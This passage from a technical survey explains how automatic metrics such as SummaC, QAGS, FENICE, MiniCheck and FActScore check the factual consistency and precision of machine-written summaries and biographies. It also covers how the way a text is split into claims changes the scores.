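| Sentence | Whole summary | 58.7% | 68.4% |

With the first model, splitting both texts into sentences raises accuracy by 14 points. With the second, it makes no difference, and the best result comes from comparing each summary sentence with the whole document. SummaC-Conv still did best with small pieces of the source, but these results suggest that much of the benefit of small pieces came from the limits of the entailment model. The last row is poor with either model, and better training can't fix this, because one source sentence will rarely support an entire summary.

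### Checking with questions

Another line of work used question answering. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS, which works in four steps:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. A model writes questions that have those answers, and a filter keeps 20 of them.
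3. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The score is the average word overlap between the paired answers.

In the paper's example, a summary of a rugby report credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. When asked who scored their first try of the season, the model answers "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, so the two answers have no overlap. A question about who "was sent to Leeds Rhino" has no answer in the article, which reports that the player went to the sin-bin. The mismatched answers show which words in a sentence are wrong, while a single probability for the whole sentence can't.

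On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements of consistency, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2. On one-sentence BBC summaries, which reword the article more, the correlation was only 0.17, still higher than the 0.09 for ROUGE-2. The human judgements of the BBC summaries were not very reliable, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.34 between annotators. Using five questions instead of 20 lowered the correlation on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries to 0.42.

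*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested each component of this process and found that the model that writes the questions and the handling of unanswerable questions mattered most. Its metric drops any question that can't be answered from the summary, since the question is then at fault, and gives a zero to any remaining question that can't be answered from the source. It also replaces word overlap with a model that rates how well two answers match. The metric improved on earlier question-based metrics by 14% on the SummaC datasets and beat the entailment methods, and combining the two approaches did better still.

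Question-based methods are slower. Laban and colleagues could check about 430 documents a minute with SummaC, but only 20 to 40 with the question-based ones they tried. The questions also target names and noun phrases, so these methods catch a wrong verb or a missing "not" only if it changes an answer.

### Extracted claims and small checkers

*FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) divides the summary more finely by having a language model extract claims. It scores each claim against a piece of the source as the entailment probability minus the contradiction probability, and keeps the best-scoring piece. The pieces are single sentences at first. If the claim mentions "the aircraft" and the sentence "a small plane", a program that tracks which phrases refer to the same thing substitutes one for the other. FENICE then checks claims that still score below 0.8 against every run of five sentences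 and against the whole document.

Subtracting the contradiction probability from the entailment probability can fail to penalize a contradicted claim if the method keeps only the highest score from any source sentence. Fabbri and colleagues give the example of a summary that says the Knicks beat the Bucks, while the source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The first source sentence has an entailment probability of 0.03 and a contradiction probability of 0.90, a difference of −0.87. The second has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, a difference of 0.06. The method therefore scores the claim at 0.06, as though the source never mentioned the result. In all but very short sources, some unrelated sentence will nearly always hide a contradiction in this way.

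Scirè and colleagues measured what each part of FENICE contributed on summaries from the strongest systems in their benchmark. Comparing sentences with sentences gave a balanced accuracy of 55.9%. Using claims from the summary raised it to 58.8%, and substituting matching phrases raised it to 61.5%. Allowing longer passages of the source raised it to 70.6%, by far the largest gain. This fits the doubts that Kryściński and colleagues had about single source sentences, and it suggests splitting the summary into small units and comparing each one with as much of the source as the claim requires.

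By then large language models could do the checking themselves, but they were expensive to run. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker with 770 million parameters, small enough to run cheaply. Its developers used GPT-4 to write training examples in which the evidence for each fact is split between two sentences. Removing either sentence usually leaves the claim unsupported, so the model has to learn to combine them. The developers merged contradicted and neutral examples into one "unsupported" class and kept the threshold at 0.5, whereas Laban and colleagues had tuned it for each dataset. Most checkers return values close to 0 or 1, which limits the effect of the threshold.

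On ten datasets with about 13,000 test items, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% and GPT-4 had 75.3%. Running the full test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting each sentence into facts before checking raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4. It also required two to four times as many checks. A good verifier can apparently check several facts in one sentence, though splitting still shows which fact is wrong.

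| Method | Unit from the summary | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC (2019) | Sentence | Whole article |
| QAGS (2020), QAFactEval (2021) | Name or noun phrase, as an answer | The answer found in the article |
| SummaC (2021) | Sentence | Each source sentence |
| FENICE (2024) | Extracted claim | Sentences, then longer passages and the whole document |
| MiniCheck (2024) | Sentence | Whole document or a large part of it |

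### Finding the evidence in a long source

Most of these methods were developed on news articles. A court judgment or a novel may be too long for the checker's input, so a search has to pick out the relevant passages first. One common approach turns every sentence into an embedding, finds the source sentences most similar to the summary sentence, and adds a few neighbouring sentences to each. The checker then scores the summary sentence against each of these passages and keeps the highest score.

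A low score can now mean either that the source doesn't support the sentence or that the search missed the passage that does. Some claims also have no single supporting passage. If a 300-page file on the bridge records one closure in each of three chapters, the claim that the bridge has closed three times follows from the file but not from any one extract. Showing that a claim is absent is harder still, because in principle the checker has to go through the whole source.

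Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested how well six metrics work on such sources. Their three datasets contain science fiction stories averaging 5,200 tokens (words or parts of words), judgments of the European Court of Human Rights averaging 14,357, and sets of computer science papers averaging 16,341. The metrics were both versions of SummaC; a larger MiniCheck model; AlignScore, which was trained on entailment and several related tasks; UniEval, which treats evaluation as question answering; and BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source.

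GPT-4o rewrote every summary in seven ways that should leave its accuracy unchanged. It replaced words with synonyms, shortened the text, simplified the sentences, paraphrased them, used a smaller vocabulary, introduced logically equivalent negations ("not open" for "closed", for example), or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. A reliable metric should barely move. These are the average scores for the court judgments:

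| Version of the summary | BARTScore | MiniCheck | SummaC-Conv | SummaC, simpler version | AlignScore | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Synonyms | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Shortened | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Simplified | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Paraphrased | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
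| Smaller vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Negated | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Source sentence added | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

MiniCheck and UniEval are the most stable metrics, except with negation, which cuts their scores by about half. On the other two datasets, negation also lowered MiniCheck from 0.56 to 0.30 on the stories and from 0.32 to 0.19 on the papers. UniEval fell from 0.68 on the stories and 0.73 on the papers to 0.32 on both. Most of the other edits changed the averages on these two datasets by 0.04 or less. The drop may reflect a real weakness with negation, but Mujahid and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked the rewrites. If GPT-4o sometimes reversed the meaning of a sentence, a lower score would be correct.

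Some of the other score changes are weaker evidence against the metrics than they appear. Copying a sentence from the source into the summary should raise an average score, because it adds a supported sentence. For the judgments, simplifying raised the SummaC and AlignScore results and shortening lowered them, probably because simplified sentences contain fewer facts that need support and shortened ones contain more. This is again an effect of the unit of comparison, since the score changes with how many facts share a sentence even when the facts stay the same. That does not explain the effect of paraphrasing, which lowered AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.38 and SummaC-Conv from 0.33 to 0.21.

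Mujahid and colleagues also scored the original summaries with different amounts of context around each retrieved sentence. The table shows how the scores changed when the context grew from no neighbouring sentences to two on each side.

| Metric | Papers | Stories | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| MiniCheck | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.47 → 0.60 |
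| SummaC-Conv | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.33 → 0.34 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 → 0.27 | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.64 |
| UniEval | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.81 → 0.84 |

AlignScore's average for the judgments rises by more than three quarters although the summaries are the same. Without human labels, the rise doesn't prove that the new scores are more accurate. But experts wrote the story summaries, so the stories should support most of their sentences, and scores of 0.10 or 0.11 are hard to believe. MiniCheck's scores are the clearest sign of what went wrong. In the tests with rewritten summaries, MiniCheck appears to have had the full document, which its 32,000-token limit allows, and its average for the unedited story summaries was 0.56. With retrieved passages, its average for the same summaries never exceeded 0.19.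 Most of that gap must come from relevant passages the search failed to retrieve.

The last test concerned dense claims, which condense material from many parts of the source. Mujahid and colleagues estimated density as the average similarity between a summary sentence and each source sentence. On the judgments, scores fell steadily as density rose, most sharply for AlignScore and BARTScore. The fall was smaller on the stories. On the papers, many metrics gave dense claims higher scores, perhaps because several papers repeat the same point and the search has more chances to find it. Again, without human labels, it is unclear whether some of the dense claims really were less accurate.

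### Novels checked by their readers

Human labels for long sources are rare because someone has to read the source. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiring 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. The 26 books averaged 121,000 tokens and came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five language models summarised each book, GPT-4 split the summaries into claims, and the readers labelled 3,158 claims as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. One book took a reader about 11 hours, and the dataset cost $5,200.

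The readers judged 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, 78% of GPT-4's and GPT-4-Turbo's, 72% of GPT-3.5's and 69% of Mixtral's. All five models are long out of date, so the dataset is more useful today for its account of what makes a claim hard to check. Half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. In one summary, a character's father pressures him to join the family business. The reader rejected this claim because the father in the book bribes people to get his son his dream job, which refutes the claim even if no sentence in the novel denies the pressure.

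Kim and colleagues then had language models check 723 of the claims, 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful, using different kinds of evidence. They left out the partly supported claims. The table gives separate F1 scores for identifying faithful and unfaithful claims.

| Evidence given to the verifier | Verifier | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.31 | 0.17 |
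| Quotations chosen by the readers | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Five passages found by keyword search | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Whole book | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Calling every claim unfaithful would give an F1 of 0.17 in the last column, so keyword search was only slightly better than no check at all. The third column shows the effect of missing evidence. An F1 of 0.78 implies that GPT-4-Turbo wrongly rejected roughly a third of the faithful claims when it worked from retrieved passages. With the whole book, it wrongly rejected at most about one in eight of them.

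Even the quotations readers had picked as evidence were not enough, probably because a short extract loses its context. Several readers also found some claims easy to judge but almost impossible to support with quotations, so finding the best few passages cannot be enough to check them. One reader had no doubt about a claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism" but struggled to find a passage to quote. Another said the right citation for a claim about writing style would be the entire book.

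The readers' general comments also covered omissions, which the claim labels could not capture. Readers complained of missing information in 85% of GPT-3.5's summaries and 52% of Claude 3 Opus's, even though Claude's had the highest precision by a wide margin.

### Verifiers in 2026

Current models can process a whole novel at far lower cost and are much stronger than Claude 3 Opus, so 0.58 is a poor guide to their performance, but comparable scores for them on whole books are hard to find. Length is still a problem, however. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that language models verify claims measurably less well as the input grows, and that the position of the evidence in the prompt substantially affects how well they do. Giving the verifier the whole source removes the risk that a search misses a passage, but the model can still overlook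 it.

Researchers still use small entailment models when they need to score many summaries with little compute. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used one to check 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model compared each summary sentence with the whole trial record, and a sentence counted as supported if its entailment probability was above 0.5. The average probability was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini.

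Williams also had one annotator rate 51 of the summaries on six scales. Unsupported claims were the most serious problem, with an average rating of 1.55, where 1 means a clear violation and 3 means none. The entailment scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the ratings overall but −0.06, essentially zero, with the ratings for unsupported claims. Williams explains that a plausible addition can score well because it doesn't contradict the record. But a model that works properly should label such an addition neutral and give it a low entailment probability. It seems at least as likely that the model handled a whole trial record poorly as a premise, as earlier entailment models did with whole news articles, and gave low scores to supported and unsupported sentences alike. With 51 summaries and one annotator, the data can't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason for caution about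 the study's main result, that adding research abstracts to the prompt raised the average entailment probability by 0.0125.

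## FActScore and factual precision, 2023

SummaC, MiniCheck and similar checkers compare a summary with the document it condenses. By 2023, people were also asking chatbots for long answers without supplying a document, and the answers often mixed correct statements with false ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, proposed splitting such an answer into claims and checking each one against a trusted text such as Wikipedia. Their metric, FActScore, made claim-level precision a standard measure, and many later metrics follow the same steps.

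### The formula and its assumptions

FActScore works out the precision of each response, with the trusted text (the knowledge source) as the reference, and then averages over prompts:

FActScore of a model = average precision over the prompts that the model answers

Every response has equal weight in the average, regardless of length. If one biography has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 40 claims, 20 of them supported, the FActScore is 75%, although only 30 of the 50 claims (60%) are supported. The average excludes prompts that the model declines to answer.

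FActScore explicitly assumes that whether the knowledge source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim matters equally, and that statements in the source do not conflict or overlap. The second assumption departs from the Pyramid method, which weights content by importance. Under FActScore, the claim that Mary I was Queen of England counts no more than a claim about where she lived as a child.

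Min and colleagues tested on biographies because these mostly contain specific, objective statements, and checked them against Wikipedia because it covers people well and is rarely inconsistent. They scored single claims rather than whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. They also rejected a separate label for partly supported sentences as too subjective.

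### Labelling 183 biographies

The researchers picked 183 people with Wikipedia articles, spread over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They asked three systems for a biography of each person: OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT then split each biography into claims, and human annotators corrected the result, dividing claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers compared the claims with English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography, and gave each claim one of three labels:

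- **Supported:** Wikipedia shows that the claim is correct.
- **Not supported:** Wikipedia contradicts the claim or has no evidence for it.
- **Irrelevant:** the claim has nothing to do with the person, or it only elaborates on another claim that turned out to be unsupported.

For example, one sentence listing Ylona Garcia's television appearances produced eight claims. Four were supported, including her appearance in ASAP. Two other appearances were not supported. The last two claims were that these other titles are television programmes. The fact-checkers marked both as irrelevant, because this doesn't matter if she wasn't in them.

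The published percentages imply that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so this sentence would score 4/8, not 4/6. The last two rows below use the same percentages to show how much the results depend on this choice and on the treatment of unanswered prompts.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
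| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score without irrelevant claims | 49.5% | 64.5% | 85.4% |
| Score if unanswered prompts count as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |

These results are for systems from 2022 and early 2023, all long obsolete. PerplexityAI's low score surprised the researchers, since a system that copied the right Wikipedia article would score 100%. Much of the shortfall came from irrelevant claims, because PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Other errors were small slips in copying. For example, according to Wikipedia, the baseball player Eric Hacker was named Pitcher of the Week, but PerplexityAI wrote Pitcher of the Year. Its citations did not indicate accuracy, since they appeared in 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

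Precision fell sharply for less famous people. ChatGPT's dropped from 80% for the best known to 16% for the most obscure, and even PerplexityAI's fell by half. All three systems also did worse towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies tend to open with facts that appear often in training data, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones.

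Two fact-checkers independently labelled a tenth of the biographies. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. These raw percentages include agreement by chance. If the labels in that tenth followed the overall proportions, chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.93 for InstructGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI, roughly as good as or better than the crowd workers' agreement on RoSE and QAPyramid.

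About 70% of the disagreements concerned claims that were open to interpretation, which the first assumption rules out. One such claim was that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article describes him as one, but the text credits the metal detector, for which he is known, to Alexander Graham Bell. The assumption of a consistent source also failed occasionally. For example, Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

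### What the error rate of under 2% refers to

Human checking was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so the researchers built an automatic estimator. InstructGPT splits a biography into claims. For each claim, a search program finds five relevant passages in the person's Wikipedia article, and a language model uses them to judge whether the claim is true. One version uses ChatGPT for this step, while the other pairs a small LLaMA model with a second check, which hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how well Wikipedia text predicts it. A claim must pass both checks. The second check rejected the false claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. The LLaMA model had accepted it, probably because of his name, although a Wikipedia passage describes him as Canadian.

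The table gives each version's estimated FActScores, followed by its F1 for identifying individual unsupported claims.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | F1, InstructGPT | F1, ChatGPT | F1, PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fact-checkers | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% | | | |
| ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA with second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
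| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The error rate is the gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and human scores for a whole system, not the share of wrong verdicts. The advertised figure of under 2% also depends on choosing the better version for each system: LLaMA for InstructGPT (1.4 points) and ChatGPT (0.4), and ChatGPT for PerplexityAI (0.8). Neither version stays below 2 points on all three systems. Random guessing comes within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's score because a little under half of InstructGPT's claims were supported.

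ChatGPT judges single claims better than LLaMA for all three systems, yet its estimates of factual precision are worse for two of them. This can happen because wrongly accepted claims offset wrongly rejected ones in the average. Suppose a model writes 100 claims, 60 of them supported. Verifier X wrongly rejects 10 supported claims and wrongly accepts 10 unsupported ones. Verifier Y accepts all the supported claims and 8 unsupported ones. X makes 20 errors but estimates precision correctly at 60%, while Y makes only 8 errors but estimates it at 68%.

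| | Claims accepted | Wrong verdicts | Error in the score | F1 for unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier X | 50 + 10 = 60 | 20 | 0 points | 0.75 |
| Verifier Y | 60 + 8 = 68 | 8 | 8 points | 0.89 |

X gets the score exactly right despite giving more than twice as many wrong verdicts as Y. X looks perfect for ranking models, but Y is much better for identifying which sentences in a biography to distrust.

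The cancelling also depends on how accurate the tested model is. If p is the true precision, a the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts and b the share of unsupported claims that it accepts, then:

estimated precision = p × a + (1 − p) × b

X accepts 5/6 of supported claims and 1/4 of unsupported ones, so its errors cancel only when true precision is 60%. At the same error rates, X would report 77.5% for a model with a true precision of 90%, and Y would report 92%. Min and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their LLaMA-based evaluator was almost exact for ChatGPT's text but almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI's, which had a higher share of supported claims. The ChatGPT-based evaluator, which mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, overestimated the precision of the two weaker systems and was nearly exact for PerplexityAI.

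When a model is accurate, most of the error in its estimated score comes from supported claims that the verifier wrongly rejects. If 99% of a model's claims are supported and the verifier wrongly rejects one supported claim in 20, the estimate will be about 94%, and most of the claims it flags will be supported. Missed evidence is a likely cause. When the researchers examined 30 of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, they found that in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence about the claim.

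### Why saying less raises the score

FActScore has no term for what a response leaves out. Adding a claim to a biography raises its expected score only if the claim is more likely to be supported than the average claim already there. In a biography with a precision of 0.9, a claim with an 85% chance of being supported lowers the expected score, though most readers would want it. An uncertain claim is less likely to lower F1, as the closing date in the bridge example showed. Since precision falls towards the end of a biography, a model can also improve its score by stopping early.

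Declining to answer can raise a model's FActScore even more. Suppose a model scores 80% on each of five famous people and 16% on each of five obscure ones, the two ends of ChatGPT's range. Its FActScore is 48%. If it declines to write about the obscure people, its score rises to 80%, even though it knows no more than before. In the human evaluation, ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts and InstructGPT almost none. Counting unanswered prompts as zero cuts ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT from 15.8 points to 7.7. A zero is harsh, though, because declining to write a biography is better than writing one that is mostly false.

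The researchers also ran their estimator on biographies of 500 other people, written by 12 language models. Two small models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca averaged 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 46. The average Vicuna biography therefore contained about 18 supported claims and 27 unsupported ones, compared with 7 and 10 for Alpaca. The score alone doesn't show this difference, and which model is preferable depends on whether the reader can check the claims.

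Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of unanswered prompts and the average number of claims along with the score. They left recall to later work, which has tried several ways of adding it. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents a way of training LLMs on synthetic text, follows part of Min and colleagues' advice by reporting the number of claims per response. It also calculates the margin of error by resampling the people described instead of individual claims. Claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together, so treating 20 of them as independent evidence would make the result look too certain.

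The incentive to say less still matters in current research. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares training methods meant to reduce false statements. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, a method called FAITH had the highest precision, but its responses contained very few claims.

### OpenFActScore

The original estimator relies on InstructGPT to split the text into claims, and the LLaMA model it used to verify them is now hard to obtain. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilds the estimator so that any model on Hugging Face, a public model repository, can do either task. Lage and Ostermann tested four openly available models as verifiers on the claims that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled.

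| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of the three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fact-checkers | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% | |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% | 55.6 |

Qwen's estimate is only 0.3 points off for InstructGPT but 18.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. This is the pattern to expect from a verifier like X, whose errors happen to cancel at one level of precision.

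To test how well each model split text into claims, Lage and Ostermann used BERTScore to compare its claims with the human-corrected ones. Gemma scored 0.867 and Olmo 0.864. This is a weak test, because changing a number in a claim barely affects BERTScore and the comparison used only the best match for each claim. They chose Olmo to split and Gemma to verify, partly because Olmo's developers have published its training data and code as well as the model.

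OpenFActScore then used this pair to rescore the existing biographies from ten of the 2023 models. The new scores correlated at over 0.99 with those from both original estimators. The ranking matched the ChatGPT version's exactly and differed from the LLaMA version's only in the order of the top two models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. But the scores were much lower. GPT-4's biographies got 73.1% from the ChatGPT version, 59.9% from the LLaMA version and 50.1% from OpenFActScore.

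The splitting is probably responsible for much of the drop. Gemma gave ChatGPT 60.0% on human-corrected claims, slightly higher than the fact-checkers' score, but 46.5% on Olmo's claims. The two tests covered different people, but the LLaMA version gave ChatGPT similar scores on both sets (58.7% and 60.4%), so the choice of people seems to matter little. OpenFActScore is therefore a good substitute for ranking models, but its percentages can't be compared with published scores from the original estimators.

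### Precision figures from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reused the biography prompts. OpenAI's model o3 listed the relevant claims in each response, then searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. With web search, 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 5.7% of o3's, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without search, the rates were 3.7% and 24.2% respectively, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

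Subtracting these error rates from 100% doesn't make them directly comparable to the 2023 scores, because the new procedure leaves out irrelevant claims, allows an "unsure" verdict and accepts evidence from the whole web. The last change may matter a great deal. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about obscure people and found support for only three. But *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that Wikipedia supports only two fifths of the biography claims that the web supports. Checking against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for methods that produce long responses. It also moved two methods from below the untrained model to above it. Even so, GPT-5's improvement over o3 is convincing, because the same grader assessed both under the same rules.

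OpenAI also tested the models on prompts typical of ChatGPT use and published the number of correct claims per response, which helps to show whether a model makes fewer errors only because it makes fewer claims. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. Per response, gpt-5-thinking made slightly fewer correct claims than o3 (7.2 versus 7.7) and far fewer wrong ones (about 0.3 versus 1.1). Human raters agreed with the automatic grader on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI found that the grader was right more often than the raters when they disagreed, but differences of a point or two are still hard to interpret at that level of agreement.

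OpenAI's newer tests have moved away from biographies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on prompts chosen to provoke them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had reported errors, and records whether a response contains any error. This measure penalizes long responses because each additional claim is another chance for an error.

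Other evaluations separate false claims from unverifiable ones. *LLMpedia* (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a sample, 68.4% of the claims were true, 30.5% were unverifiable and 1.2% were false. FActScore would count both the unverifiable and the false claims as unsupported. A companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), examined 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of true claims fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, similar to the decline in 2023, but the share of false claims stayed below 2%.

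The data don't fully support the companion paper's conclusion that the model doesn't make more false statements about obscure subjects and that there is just less evidence to check its claims against. No published page would contradict an invented detail about a little-known person, so some of the unverifiable claims may well be false.

Incomplete evidence can also make precision look far lower than it is. Jafari and colleagues used the original 183 biography prompts and found precision of 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 13.3% for GPT-4o mini, far below InstructGPT's 42.5% in 2023. These newer models are unlikely to be so much less accurate. The researchers checked claims only against the documents their search retrieved. Their reference lists for biographies averaged 11.4 facts, while the models wrote about 30 claims per biography, so many correct claims probably had no matching evidence.

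A model that makes almost no factual errors on familiar topics can still make many on harder questions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, with web search, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims contained factual errors in each of five areas, including law and finance. In *HalluHard* (2026), a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the same model with web search had a hallucination rate of 38.2% overall and 35.6% on legal cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 30.2% with search and 60.0% without it.

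## How the splitting of text changes the score

Lage and Ostermann's tests of OpenFActScore suggest that the way a text is split can change its precision by more than ten points, even with the same verifier. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, so the rule for splitting text into claims also affects how much each error counts.

### Splitting one sentence

Suppose a summary of the bridge inspection report contains this sentence: "On 13 March the council closed the bridge's road, footpath and cycle lane because of a crack in a pier, and it expects them to reopen by September if the steel arrives on time, a frustrating wait for everyone." The report gives the date as 3 March and supports the other facts. A full decomposition has five steps:

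1. Separate the conjuncts. "Road, footpath and cycle lane" yields three claims about the closure. The cause, the reopening and the remark about the wait yield one each.
2. Resolve the pronouns. "It expects them to reopen" becomes "The council expects the road, footpath and cycle lane to reopen".
3. Keep the qualifiers. "Expects" and "if the steel arrives on time" stay in the claim, because "The road will reopen by September" is a stronger statement than the one in the summary.
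4. Drop what nobody can check. "A frustrating wait" is an opinion.
5. Remove duplicates. A model may also list "The road closed in March", which already follows from the claim with the full date.

Published methods take these steps in different orders and stop at different points. The instructions in *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical facts, split "X can cause drowsiness, dizziness, and confusion" into three claims in consumer health advice, but keep each sentence of a clinical case description as one claim by default. Both rules are defensible, and no general principle determines where to stop splitting. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which plainly contains two claims. Splitting it further eventually produces "California exists".

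### One error or three

The wrong date can end up in one claim or in several. For the last column of this table, we assume that the rest of the summary contains seven more claims, all supported.

| Treatment of the closure | Supported claims in the sentence | Precision of the sentence | Precision of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim for the whole closure | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| One claim each for road, footpath and cycle lane, all with the date | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
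| The same three claims without the date, and a fourth for the date | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 12/13 = 0.92 |

Every row uses the same text with the same error. Splitting the text more finely lowers the score if it repeats the error in several claims, and raises the score if it confines the error to one claim.

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on biographies of 500 people, which Min and colleagues had generated with 12 language models. They changed only the splitting method and kept the biographies and the verifier fixed. One method used PredPatt, a rule-based program that splits sentences by their grammar. The others prompted the same OpenAI model with different instructions and worked examples, including a set from WiCE, an entailment dataset. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues wrote another set themselves, based on Bertrand Russell's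 idea that an atomic fact gives a property of one thing or a relation between things.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples, other instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
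| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt based on Russell | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

The scores range from 24.1% to 35.3%, but PredPatt accounts for most of that range. Many of the claims it produces are not in the text. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about John Nash's education into a claim that "the bachelor" had a master's degree. Scores from the five prompts differ by only 2.3 points, although one prompt produces more than twice as many claims as another. Over thousands of biographies, the effects of repeated errors and repeated correct facts on the score seem largely to cancel out.

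The ranking of the 12 models is also fairly stable. Four of the five prompts give the same order, and the WiCE prompt swaps two neighbouring pairs, but PredPatt moves GPT-4 from first place to third. Since all five prompts ran on one model, the much larger shift in OpenFActScore may mean the choice of splitting model matters more than the wording of the prompt.

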